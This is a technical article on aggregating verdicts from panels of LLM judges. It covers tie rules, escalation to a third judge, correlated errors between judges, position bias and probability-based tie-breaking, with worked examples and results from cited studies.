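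The rule treats a grader as a measuring instrument, whose failures should not count against the system being tested. A wrong or wrongly formatted answer is the system's own failure, so it scores zero and stays in the denominator. The rule suits crashes better than ties. A crash usually has nothing to do with the quality of the response, but judges often split because a response is borderline.

Running an item more than once can hide ties. Inspect combines each item's runs before it counts unscored items, and its default average skips runs without a score. An item with one pass and one tie therefore gets 1.0 and counts as fully scored. If each run had an independent 15% chance of a tie, about 28% of items would have at least one tie in two runs, but Inspect would list only about 2% as unscored. The scores for individual runs still show the ties.

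A missing verdict also needs its own label. The judges in *SynthAVE* decide whether a product description supports a claim about the product, such as what color it is. They answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the description does not settle the question, and it is the right answer for 36.5% of the items. But the pipeline also records "unknown" when it can't read a judge's reply, so the failure counts as a vote that the description does not settle the question.

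### What dropping ties does to a score

Ties are more common on hard items, so dropping tied items makes a test easier. On one of the datasets Kohli tested, the nine-judge panel was right on 90.9% of items when all the judges agreed and on 63.1% when they did not. In the earlier mixture of easy items and toss-ups, 82% of items should pass. With two judges, dropping ties removes half of the toss-ups but fewer than one in ten of the easy items. Toss-ups fall from 20% of the test to 12%, and the measured pass rate is 85%.

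Comparing two systems can give the wrong result even if both take the same test, because the judges may split on different items for each system. Suppose a second system has 66 passes, 29 fails and 5 ties.

| System | Ties fail | Half credit | Ties dropped | Ties pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (60 passes, 25 fails, 15 ties) | 60.0% | 67.5% | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| Second (66 passes, 29 fails, 5 ties) | 66.0% | 68.5% | 69.5% | 71.0% |

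The second system leads in the first two columns and trails in the last two. Someone who saw only the "ties dropped" column would choose the first system without knowing that its lead depends on how ties are counted.

Dropping ties also rewards a system for confusing its judges. If the first system's developer trained it to give vaguer answers and ten of its 25 clear fails became ties, its score would rise from 70.6% to 80% with no new passes.

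The remedy is to publish the counts, such as "60 passes, 25 fails, 15 undecided", so that readers can apply any tie rule they like. If there is room for only a headline figure, the developer can give the score on decided items together with the coverage (here 85%) and the range from 60% to 75%. The pass rate for all 100 items falls within that range however the ties are counted.

In *SynthAVE*, an expert checked 400 labels, rejected 12 and was unsure about six. The paper reports a rejection rate of 3.0% if the unsure cases count as acceptable, 3.0% if they are left out, and 4.5% if they count as rejected. Readers can therefore see that the unsure cases change the rate by only 1.5 percentage points at most.

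Such a range covers only the uncertainty from ties. The judges may also be wrong about items they decided, so the true rate can lie outside the range. In the earlier table for four judges, for example, a true rate of 10% was below the measured rate whether ties counted as fails or as passes.

### Fewer answers, but more reliable ones

Withholding verdicts has a clearer benefit when someone will use the verdicts individually, for example as labels in a medical database. If the earlier panel of four judges with 80% accuracy returns nothing on ties, 96.8% of the verdicts it returns are right, compared with 89.6% if a coin flip decides the ties.

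Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues use separate names for these quantities. "Accuracy" is the share of all questions that the panel answers correctly, "yield" is its coverage, and "trust" is the share of its answers that are correct:

trust = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(incorrect)).

Raising the number of matching votes required provably cannot raise accuracy or yield, because a stricter threshold only turns some answers into "no consensus". Trust improves if most of those answers were wrong.

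They tested this with repeated calls to Llama 3 models. In one experiment, 50 calls voted on multiplication problems, and trust rose from 0.61 to 0.88 as the threshold became stricter. On sums with several operations, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.65, so about a third of the answers were still wrong. In a second experiment, the model extracted three facts from 500 reports on heart patients. Trust rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for the severity of a leaking mitral valve. The model already read the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat well, and trust there rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

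Their theory explains why the benefit varies. On a given question, each of a model's votes has probability η of falling on one of many scattered wrong answers. Otherwise, the model chooses one tempting wrong answer with probability δ and the right answer with probability 1 − δ, so a single vote is right with probability (1 − η)(1 − δ). Scattered votes rarely reach a strict threshold, so the panel withholds its verdict. But if δ is above 0.5, the tempting answer usually wins, and the chance that a plurality picks it approaches certainty as the panel grows, so withholding verdicts on ties does not prevent these errors.

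When a vote ties, Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues consider returning no consensus, querying the model again until one answer leads, or choosing among the leading answers at random. They call the random choice "only slightly inferior" to further queries, which is true for the panels of 10 to 50 votes they have in mind. With 50 independent votes that are each right 60% of the time, a yes-or-no question ties 4.0% of the time, and breaking ties with one more vote instead of at random raises overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. With two judges that are each right 80% of the time, ties are much more common, and the extra vote raises accuracy by 9.6 points.

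### Asking a third judge only after a split

The cheapest form of escalation works as follows for a pass/fail question:

1. Ask two judges.
2. If they agree, return their verdict.
3. If they disagree, ask a third judge and return the third judge's verdict.

Calling a third judge only when the first two disagree always gives the same result as a majority vote of all three. If the first two agree, the third can't change the outcome, and if they disagree, the third casts the deciding vote under either procedure. This holds for each item, whether or not the judges' errors are independent.

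The savings depend on how often the first two split. Independent judges split with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average number of calls is 2 + 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.8 this is 2.32 instead of 3. The accuracy is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × p = 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 89.6%,

as for three judges who always vote. Two judges who agree more often save more. In the benchmark by Shaik and colleagues, the two judges left after removing Gemini split on 11.1% of claims. Starting with them and calling Gemini only on a split would need 2.11 calls per claim and reproduce every verdict of the full panel. Starting with Claude and Gemini would need 2.22.

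Shaik and colleagues have all three judges vote on every claim, which also has advantages. A full set of votes shows how often each judge disagrees with the others, whereas a third judge called only for splits never votes on the items the first two agree on. It also distinguishes a 3–0 verdict from a 2–1 verdict. If the judges are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time with three judges and 94.1% with two. A pipeline can recover some of this information by calling all three judges on a random sample of items. Escalation is also slower than calling all three at once, because the third call cannot start until the first two finish.

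For cheap AI judges, the savings may be too small to matter. *SynthAVE* used 267,246 judgments, which cost $290.50, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that price, skipping 680 of every 3,000 calls saves 74 cents. The method is worth more when the third judge is an expensive model or a person.

### Who should cast the deciding vote

With independent judges at 80%, the third judge decides 32% of items and gets a fifth of them wrong. Those errors affect 6.4% of all items, compared with 4% on which the first two judges were both wrong. Most of the mistakes therefore occur on the items that reach the third judge, which is a reason to choose that judge with more care than the others. If r is the deciding judge's accuracy on split items, the overall accuracy is

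p² + 2p(1 − p) × r.

At p = 0.8, each ten-point increase in r adds 3.2 points. The table compares several arrangements under the same assumptions, with the expert right on 95% of splits and every other judge right on 80%.

| Arrangement | Average calls per item | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, no verdict on a split | 2 | 64.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| Two judges, coin on a split | 2 | 80.0% | 20.0% | none |
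| Two judges, third on a split | 2.32 | 89.6% | 10.4% | none |
| Three judges on every item | 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | none |
| Two judges, expert on a split | 2.32 | 94.4% | 5.6% | none |
| New pairs of judges until a pair agrees | 2.94 | 94.1% | 5.9% | none |
| Five judges on every item | 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | none |

Asking new pairs of judges until a pair agrees takes slightly fewer calls than a permanent panel of three and is almost as accurate as a panel of five. A pair agrees on 68% of items, so the pipeline needs an average of 1/0.68 pairs, or about 2.9 calls, and an agreeing pair is right 0.64/0.68, or about 94%, of the time. But these figures depend heavily on the judges making errors independently. On a toss-up item, half of all new pairs split again, and a pair that agrees is as likely to be wrong as right. A developer would need to stop after two or three pairs have split and record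 no verdict.

The deciding judge should normally be one who has not voted yet. Suppose four judges, each with 80% accuracy, split two to two, and the pipeline gives the first judge a casting vote. That judge is on the right side of half of the ties, so the panel's accuracy is 89.6%, the same as with a coin flip. A casting vote beats a coin flip only if its holder is more accurate than the other members. A fifth judge with the same accuracy is right on 80% of the ties, which raises the panel's accuracy to 94.2%.

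*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI-written code for engineering simulations, gives a designated judge more power than that. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 assess each case separately, and GPT-6 Astra adjudicates whenever they disagree on any label. A 2–1 vote therefore goes to the adjudicator instead of counting as a majority. If all four judges were independent and right 80% of the time, adjudication would not improve accuracy, because a 2–1 majority is also right 80% of the time. Accuracy would stay at 89.6% while the average number of calls rose from 3 to 3.48. The arrangement makes sense only if the adjudicator is better than the initial judges on the cases they disagree on. The pipeline also makes up to three attempts to get a valid judgment, which makes it less likely that a failed call leaves only two judges.

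A human expert is the usual choice for the deciding judge when mistakes are serious. If each AI judge is 80% accurate, the expert would see 320 of every 1,000 items with two judges and 154 with four. But the expert's accuracy on splits, r, may be lower than on ordinary items. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the texts that divided the models also tended to divide the doctoral students. If an expert is right on only 70% of splits, the two-judge arrangement reaches 86.4% accuracy, less than if an independent AI judge with 80% accuracy decided the splits instead.

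### Nine judges with two effective votes

All of these figures assume that judges err independently. Kohli measured how far that assumption fails for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main test used three language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two hypotheses. Each item has labels from 100 human annotators, and the most common label serves as the correct answer. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, divided equally among items with low, medium and high disagreement between annotators.

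For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The average correlation, φ, then gives the number of effective votes among k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges have nine effective votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and one if they all make exactly the same errors. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

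Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if its judges erred independently. The simulation gave each judge its measured error rates for easy, medium and hard items, then drew the nine votes separately. In a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the task is to pick the better of two AI responses.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
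|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The real panels fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of independent ones on the three inference datasets and about 7 points short on RewardBench. The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it elsewhere. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

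Ties hardly affect these results, except in the one comparison the panel won. It beat the best judge on MNLI by 0.2 points, or two items, and Kohli had used a hash to break the panel's 11 ties. On the other datasets, the gaps are too large for ties to explain.

The human labels also contained ties. On 28 of the 3,000 inference items, two labels shared the highest count among the 100 annotators, for example 49 for "neutral", 49 for "contradiction" and 2 for "entailment". The dataset's "correct" answer for these items was whichever tied label a Python counter had stored first, which its documentation did not mention. When Kohli switched all 28 to the other label, the panel's accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points.

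Close human votes matter beyond those 28 items. All nine judges chose the wrong answer on 51 MNLI items, 36 of which came from the third of the dataset with the most human disagreement. On average, 35.3% of the annotators chose the same "wrong" answer as the panel. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity cannot fully explain the shared errors, because the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

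### What correlated errors do to escalation

Correlation between judges' errors makes splits rarer, so a third judge is called less often, but it also makes the third judge less useful. The earlier pair of judges, with 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.39, split on 19.5% of items, so calling a third judge to settle splits brings the average to only 2.20 calls per item. Both judges are right on 70.2% of items and both are wrong on 10.2%.

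How often the third judge is right on those splits depends on why the judges' verdicts are correlated. Suppose the only reason is that some items are harder than others. Each item then has its own chance of a right verdict, and we can model these chances with a beta distribution, a common choice for rates that vary. Under this model, a third judge of the same kind is right on only 63% of splits, because judges split more often on hard items. Overall accuracy is 82.6%, compared with 89.6% if the verdicts were independent.

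Even a perfect third judge would raise accuracy only to 89.8%, because the first two judges agree on the wrong answer for 10.2% of items and the third is never called on those. If the first two judges were independent, a perfect third would raise accuracy to 96%. A developer who finds that judges rarely split should therefore check some of the agreed items before concluding that the judges are good.

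Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 confident but wrong verdicts from a model called Jev Choice and had three language models judge the same items. Across three settings, 96% to 97% of the 252 new verdicts repeated the error. On all seven rating tasks with ordered scores, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. A second judge would rarely disagree with the first on items like those 84, so a pipeline that calls a third judge only when the first two disagree would seldom call one.

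### Choosing the third judge

The quantity to measure is r, the candidate's accuracy on items where the first two judges disagree, because overall accuracy can mislead. If the third judge is almost a copy of the first, it sides with the first on nearly every such item, so the panel costs more to run but almost always returns the first judge's verdict.

A model from another company will not necessarily judge differently. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, as did the two from Meta. The lowest correlation mentioned was 0.16, between Gemini and Llama 4 Scout. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also helped slightly.

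*SynthAVE* gives stronger support for mixing model families. Its 21 judges are seven models with three different prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges using the same model and 0.34 between judges using different models. Panels of three different models with one prompt averaged 91.8% accuracy, while panels of one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. When adding a third judge on this task, changing the model would therefore work better than rewording the prompt.

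By Kohli's formula, all 21 judges amount to about 2.6 effective votes. The full panel was still right on about 95% of items, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge, so a low number of effective votes does not prove that a panel is useless. But the comparison favors the panel because of how the researchers determined the correct answers. The program that generated each item also labeled it, and the researchers accepted that label as correct without human review if the panel's majority matched it. This happened for 88.9% of items, and an expert decided the remaining 1,416.

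*SynthAVE* resolves ties in favor of the most accurate of the tied judges, and also advises sending items with low agreement to a human. The panel was 65.1% accurate on the 172 items where the winning label had less than half of the votes, compared with 98.8% where it had more than 85%. Reviewing those 172 items, 1.4% of the total, would find about a tenth of the panel's errors. Reviewing every item with 70% agreement or less would cover 11% of the items and find roughly half of the errors. The researchers instead reviewed items where the panel disagreed with the original label, so they could miss a tied item if the tie-break happened to match that label.

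A small set of items with known answers is enough to start choosing judges in this way. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use such a set to sort candidate judges into three groups. Their method drops copies, which add no information to the existing votes; adds complements, which improve the panel generally; and calls specialists only for the kinds of item where they help. It stops adding judges when the improvement on held-back items becomes too small. For a panel of two, the same procedure could show that no available third judge is worth calling, or that one model should replace both.

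### When a panel loses its tie-breaker

Some pipelines instead go from three judges to two. *DLawBench* scores AI systems on legal consultations with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Each judge's score is the share of requirements it marks as met, and the benchmark takes the median of the three scores. If a judge and the system under test come from the same developer, the benchmark excludes that judge and takes the mean of the other two scores.

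The median of three scores and the mean of two handle disagreement differently. If three judges give scores of 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, the score two of them agree on. If one of the judges who gave a 1 withdraws, the mean of the remaining scores is 0.5. If the judge who gave the 0 withdraws, the mean is 1. The mean of two scores never needs a tie-breaker, but it gives a strict or lenient judge half the influence over the result.

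The researchers tested the effect by replacing the median with the mean in 168,383 sets of three scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for whether a system addressed the important legal issues changed by 0.066 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half the cases. The overall score for legal reasoning changed by 0.038 on average.

Eight of the 26 systems on the leaderboard, including the top five, come from the judges' developers and so have scores from only two judges. The fifth and sixth systems, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, are only 0.005 apart on legal reasoning, and the benchmark used a mean for Claude and a median for Qwen. Changes to the scores of single consultations can cancel out over hundreds of cases, so the different rules may not have altered the order. Also scoring every system with the mean would show whether they did. Replacing the missing judge with one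 from a fourth developer would keep the panel at three, but not all systems would have the same judges.

### Evidence instead of another vote

When judges split because they lack a fact, another opinion may add little. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an AI judge checks answers to factual questions without a reference answer. If it is too uncertain, it retrieves evidence and judges again. If it is still uncertain, it withholds its verdict and flags the item for a human. The researchers found that retrieval restored much of the coverage lost to abstention while keeping the judge's error rate under control. A pipeline could treat a split as a sign of uncertainty and follow the same steps. For the EBITDA claim, the evidence might be the source spreadsheet or a clearer rule on whether an unlabeled $420 million counts.

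*JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to panels that agree. It studies cases where all the judges accept the same false statement, and estimates when agreement is likely to reflect a shared error. It then checks the riskiest "accept" decisions against evidence instead of asking for more votes. In the correlated example above, such checks could reach the 10.2% of items on which both judges are wrong, which a pipeline that escalates only splits would never examine.

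## Ties when two answers are compared in both orders

When an AI judge compares two answers in both orders to offset position bias, every comparison has an even number of votes. A judge that always prefers the first answer shown therefore splits its votes evenly every time.

A third call to the same judge would make the number of votes odd, but it would have to show one of the answers first. If the judge always chooses the first answer, the order in the third call determines the winner, so choosing that order at random is the same as tossing a coin.

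Position bias can cause many splits even if the judge prefers the right answer on average. Suppose the judge picks the better answer with probability a when it comes first and b when it comes second. The two votes split when exactly one of them is right, which has probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

The table shows three judges that are each right 60% of the time on average.

| Right when the better answer is first / second | Both votes right | Split | Both votes wrong | Right among decided |
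|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 36% | 48% | 16% | 69% |
| 80% / 40% | 32% | 56% | 12% | 73% |
| 100% / 20% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

If each split earns half credit, all three judges score 60%, which is also their average accuracy on a single call with the answers in random order. The second call does not raise that average, but it shows which verdicts depend on the order. An evaluator who drops the splits would instead report scores from 69% to 100% for the same judges.

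### The MT-Bench rule

The best-known rule for these splits comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts count as a tie. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule as the baseline for its own method.

The rule prevents a judge from awarding an answer a win purely because of its position. But the recorded tie doesn't show whether the judge found the answers equally good or chose whichever came first. The rule also doesn't provide a way to choose a winner when someone needs one.

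### Lower temperature, more ties

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* shows how much that choice can matter. The researchers had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B-IT judge 40 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer. Half the pairs came from LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows instructions better, and half from JudgeBench, which tests whether they can recognize correct answers.

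Each decision combined four votes. The researchers drew two prompts at random from 48 wordings of the same instructions and used each prompt with the two answers in both orders. They collected eight such groups of votes per item, or 320 groups for each judge at each temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, and the researchers kept unreadable replies as a fourth category.

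They then applied three rules to the same votes. The original rule returned an answer only if it had more votes than any other category, and otherwise abstained. The second used a fair coin toss to choose an answer when the votes split two to two between the answers, and otherwise matched the original. The third ignored "tie" votes and unreadable replies, then returned the answer with more of the remaining votes. If there is one vote for an answer, two for "tie" and one unreadable reply, the original rule abstains and the third returns the answer. The original and third rules both abstain when the votes split two to two between the answers.

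Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of two–two splits from 19.06% (61 groups) to 38.75% (124 groups). The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points. The 95% intervals are wide partly because they account for multiple comparisons.

| Change in Qwen's results | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ties abstain | −1.88 | −14.43 to 10.68 |
| Accuracy, fair coin on two–two splits | +7.97 | −0.87 to 16.81 |
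| Accuracy, only votes for an answer count | −4.69 | −17.85 to 8.48 |
| Wrong verdicts, ties abstain | −12.81 | −23.07 to −2.56 |
| Accuracy effect with the coin minus effect with abstention | +9.84 | 1.68 to 18.01 |

The intervals for all three accuracy changes include zero, so this experiment alone cannot show whether the lower temperature made Qwen more or less accurate under any of the rules. The difference between the coin and abstention is clearer. It follows from the increase in ties, because a coin turns half of them into right answers:

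accuracy with coin = accuracy with abstention + ½ × share of two–two splits.

Splits rose by 19.69 points, so the effect of temperature had to differ by half of that, 9.84 points, between the two rules.

The rules differed again in all three later tests, by 8.44 points with fresh calls on the same items, 3.94 on 200 new items and 4.43 on another 120. None of the intervals included zero. In an analysis they chose after seeing the data, the researchers pooled the first three collections, which cover 240 items, and found that accuracy with the coin rose by 2.88 points (interval 1.02 to 4.73). With abstention, the estimated change in accuracy was negative in every collection, but the interval always included zero.

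Lowering the temperature raised Gemma's two–two splits only from 6.88% to 7.81%. The tie rule changed the effect of temperature by an estimated 0.47 points, with an interval that included zero. A developer therefore can't assume that a lower temperature will produce many more ties with every judge.

### How a repeatable judge produces more splits

Lowering Qwen's temperature reduced the chance of two identical calls giving different verdicts from 35.4% to 0.6%. But it also made Qwen's preference for a position more repeatable.

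Suppose a judge finds two answers equally good and chooses the first one shown 70% of the time. Four votes, two in each order, then split evenly 42% of the time. If a lower temperature makes the judge choose the first answer shown every time, each call is repeatable, but the votes always split evenly.

Qwen's ties at temperature 0 fit this explanation. Across five collections of votes, it produced 929 two–two splits, and in 905 of them all four calls chose the first answer shown. At temperature 1, this happened in 357 of 601 splits. At temperature 0, all four calls chose the same position in 909 splits, and in 19 one prompt favored the first position and the other the second. These two kinds of split would be about equally common if the order made no difference to Qwen's verdicts.

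The new ties came mostly from close comparisons. On the 18 of 40 items where Qwen's average preference for one answer over the other at temperature 1 was at most 25 points, ties rose by an average of 36.8 points. On the 19 items where it preferred the right answer by more than 25 points, ties rose by only 0.7 points.

The researchers also tried to shift the position preference by adding a false statement that Candidate B, the second answer shown, was usually better. Splits in which all four of Qwen's calls chose the first answer fell from 10.97% of vote groups to 4.17%, while splits in which all four chose the second rose from 0.97% to 3.06%. This is good evidence that position preference produces these splits. However, the total share of two–two splits fell only from 17.71% to 15.07%, and the interval for that change included zero.

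The same kind of test on Gemma, with a statement favoring Candidate A, was inconclusive. The first answer was always labeled A, so the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter.

### Fewer wrong verdicts and fewer right ones

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* includes a simple model of how position affects a four-vote decision. Each order contributes two independent votes, and the judge never answers "tie". The judge is right with probability π + δ in one order and π − δ in the other. Its average accuracy, π, stays fixed while δ, the effect of position, grows.

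Take π = 0.6. If δ = 0, all four votes are right with probability 0.6. The panel returns the right answer when at least three votes are right:

4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 47.5%.

The chance of a two–two split is 34.6%, the same as for any four independent judges with this accuracy. Breaking these ties with a coin flip gives the correct answer half the time, which raises accuracy from 47.5% to 47.5% + 17.3% = 64.8%.

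At δ = 0.4, the judge is always right in one order and right 20% of the time in the other. The panel is therefore certain to get two right votes, and it has a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of getting at least one more, which makes a majority. The other 64% of the time, the votes split two to two. If a coin flip breaks these ties, it picks the right answer half the time, so accuracy is 36% + 32% = 68%.

| Right in one order / the other | Right majority | Split | Wrong majority | Accuracy with a coin |
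|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 47.5% | 34.6% | 17.9% | 64.8% |
| 80% / 40% | 46.1% | 39.0% | 14.9% | 65.6% |
| 100% / 20% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0% | 68.0% |

As the order of the answers affects votes more, both right and wrong majorities turn into ties. Accuracy falls if ties count as abstentions, because the right answers lost to ties earn no credit. It rises if ties are broken by a coin flip, which gets half of them right, including half of those that would otherwise have been wrong verdicts.

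The Brier loss, a common error measure, can hide a drop in right answers. It is the squared distance between the vote shares and the correct answer. It falls from 0.44 to 0.36 between the first and last rows, which looks like an improvement, even though accuracy with abstention drops by more than 11 points. For Qwen, the Brier loss fell from 0.485 to 0.341 when the temperature went from 1 to 0.

The paper proves that accuracy with abstention falls steadily as δ grows if π is between one-half and two-thirds. For better judges, it can rise. If a judge is right 80% of the time in both orders, four votes give a correct majority 81.9% of the time. If it is right 100% of the time in one order and 60% in the other, they do so 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time.

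### Putting a price on abstention

The best tie rule depends on how bad it is to return no answer. The paper sets the cost of a wrong answer at 1 and the cost of an abstention at c, which is between 0 and 1. The expected loss is

L = P(wrong) + c × P(abstain).

At c = 0, a panel could achieve zero loss by always abstaining. At c = 1, abstaining adds as much loss as a wrong decision, so minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing accuracy.

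On a two–two split between a right and a wrong answer, abstention has a loss of c and a fair coin has an average loss of 0.5, so abstention is better only if c is below 0.5. For example, if a pipeline has to send one of two answers to a waiting user, sending neither may be almost as bad as sending the wrong one, which favors the coin. If someone can easily review the pair later, c is low, which favors abstention.

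The same formula can help a developer choose the temperature. With abstention on ties, lowering Qwen's temperature to 0 changed the estimated loss by

−0.128 + 0.147c.

Wrong verdicts fell by 12.8 points and abstentions rose by 14.7. The lower temperature had the smaller estimated loss unless c was above 0.872, but the intervals were wide and supported the lower temperature only for c below 0.165. With the coin, the estimated loss was lower at every value of c, but the intervals all included zero.

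A developer can also use the loss to decide whether to use four votes instead of one. On 120 new items at temperature 0, replacing a single Qwen call with four votes and abstention cut wrong verdicts by 15.3 points but added 26.8 points of abstentions, so accuracy fell by 11.5 points. Four votes had the lower loss only if an abstention counted as less than about 0.57 of an error. When a coin flip decided two–two splits, four votes were about 1.7 points more accurate than one. If each call has a cost λ, the developer also needs to add 3λ to the four-vote method's loss for the three extra calls.

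### When the judge itself says "tie"

Some judges are allowed to answer "tie". The MT-Bench rule records a tie whether such a judge answers "tie" in both orders or picks a different answer in each, although only in the first case has the judge said directly that the answers are equally good. If the judge picks an answer in one order and says "tie" in the other, the baseline that Wang and colleagues use also records a tie. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, count this as a win for the chosen answer in their own two-call baselines, because that gave better results.

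They also tested whether allowing ties reduces position bias. Each judge compared 336 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations that human raters considered tied, seeing every pair in both orders, for a total of 672 verdicts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose a winner, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. When it could also answer "tie", it picked the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and called 253 ties. The gap between the positions shrank from 14.6% of all verdicts to 3.1%.

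In the forced choice, Qwen3-Next-80B chose the second translation 54 more times than the first. With ties allowed, it chose the first only four more times than the second, even though it answered "tie" just 32 times. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no position bias in the forced choice.

Humans considered all of these pairs tied, so the judges should have answered "tie" much more often than they did. The rate also depended on the prompt. With three slightly different versions, Gemini answered "tie" in 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of its verdicts, while DeepSeek's rate stayed between 28.9% and 32.6%. A developer who counts "tie" as an ordinary vote can therefore change how many comparisons end in a tie by rewording the prompt.

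### A model that learns how to read ties

Dadkhahi and colleagues deal with this by learning from labeled examples what a judge's votes usually mean. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and sets the odds that one beats the other equal to the ratio of their strengths. Davidson extended it to ties in 1970. In the form used here, the probabilities that answer A wins, answer B wins or the two tie are

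P(A) = e^u / Z, P(B) = e^(−u) / Z, P(tie) = e^η / Z,

where Z = e^u + e^(−u) + e^η makes them add up to 1. The number u is positive if A is ahead and negative if B is ahead. A higher η makes ties more likely without changing the odds of A against B.

The method calculates u and η from the votes. If n calls return n_A votes for A, n_B for B and n_T for "tie", then

u = β × ½ log[(n_A + 1) / (n_B + 1)]

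η = η₀ + γ × log[(n_T + 1) / (n + 1)].

The first formula measures the margin among votes that name a winner. The second uses the share of "tie" votes, and therefore also the non-tie rate (how often the judge names a winner). Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

The researchers fit β, η₀ and γ on a small set of comparisons with known answers. They choose the values that bring the predicted probabilities closest to those answers, using a score that penalizes predicting the wrong winner more than predicting a tie.

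To turn the probabilities into a verdict, the method assigns a loss of 2 for naming the wrong winner and 1 for confusing a win with a tie. The expected loss is then 2P(B) + P(tie) for returning A and P(A) + P(B) for returning "tie". A is the better choice when P(A) is greater than P(B) + P(tie), which requires P(A) to be above one-half because the three probabilities add up to 1.

The table shows three possible outcomes of ten votes, with β, η₀ and γ all set to 1 for illustration.

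| Votes for A / B / tie | P(A) | P(B) | P(tie) | Plurality | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 / 2 | 73.6% | 8.2% | 18.2% | A | A |
| 5 / 3 / 2 | 44.0% | 29.3% | 26.6% | A | Tie |
| 4 / 4 / 2 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 27.0% | A and B level | Tie |

Plurality voting treats the first two rows alike, but the model requires stronger evidence for A than a lead of five to three. With different fitted values, it could name A the winner on that lead, or name a winner even when most of the votes are "tie". Naming a winner despite a majority of ties is useful for a judge that returns "tie" too often.

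When there is an exact split between A and B, the model's verdict is always "tie", whatever the fitted values are. Equal counts make u zero, so P(A) and P(B) are equal and both below one-half. This is a sensible result if the answers may be equally good, but it leaves the split unresolved on items with one right answer, such as those Qwen and Gemma judged above.

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested their method on translation comparisons and on RewardBench 2, a collection of AI responses for testing judges. The method consistently had lower average error and higher pairwise accuracy than majority voting and other standard ways of combining votes. Measured against a consensus of human raters, it matched or beat individual raters. The summary of the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, still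 recommends human review when the stakes are high.

### Using probabilities to break a split

A vote also discards information about how close the judge came to choosing a different outcome. *TrustJudge* recovers some of this information by using the probability the judge assigns to each outcome. It adds each outcome's probabilities from the two orders and returns the outcome with the highest total.

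For example, suppose the judge compares two answers to the earlier EBITDA question.

| Order | Answer A wins | Tie | Answer B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| B shown first | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| Total | 125% | 10% | 65% |

The two calls split one to one when counted as votes. The totals favor A because the judge's confidence in A when A came first was much higher than its confidence in B when B came first. A preference for the first position largely cancels out in the totals if it adds about the same amount in both orders.

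*TrustJudge* also offers a method based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The method calculates the perplexity of the two answers in each order and returns the verdict from the order with the lower value. This always settles a one–one split, but there is less reason to trust the verdict. If the judge prefers whichever answer comes first, the method picks the first answer in the lower-perplexity order, which may not be the better one.

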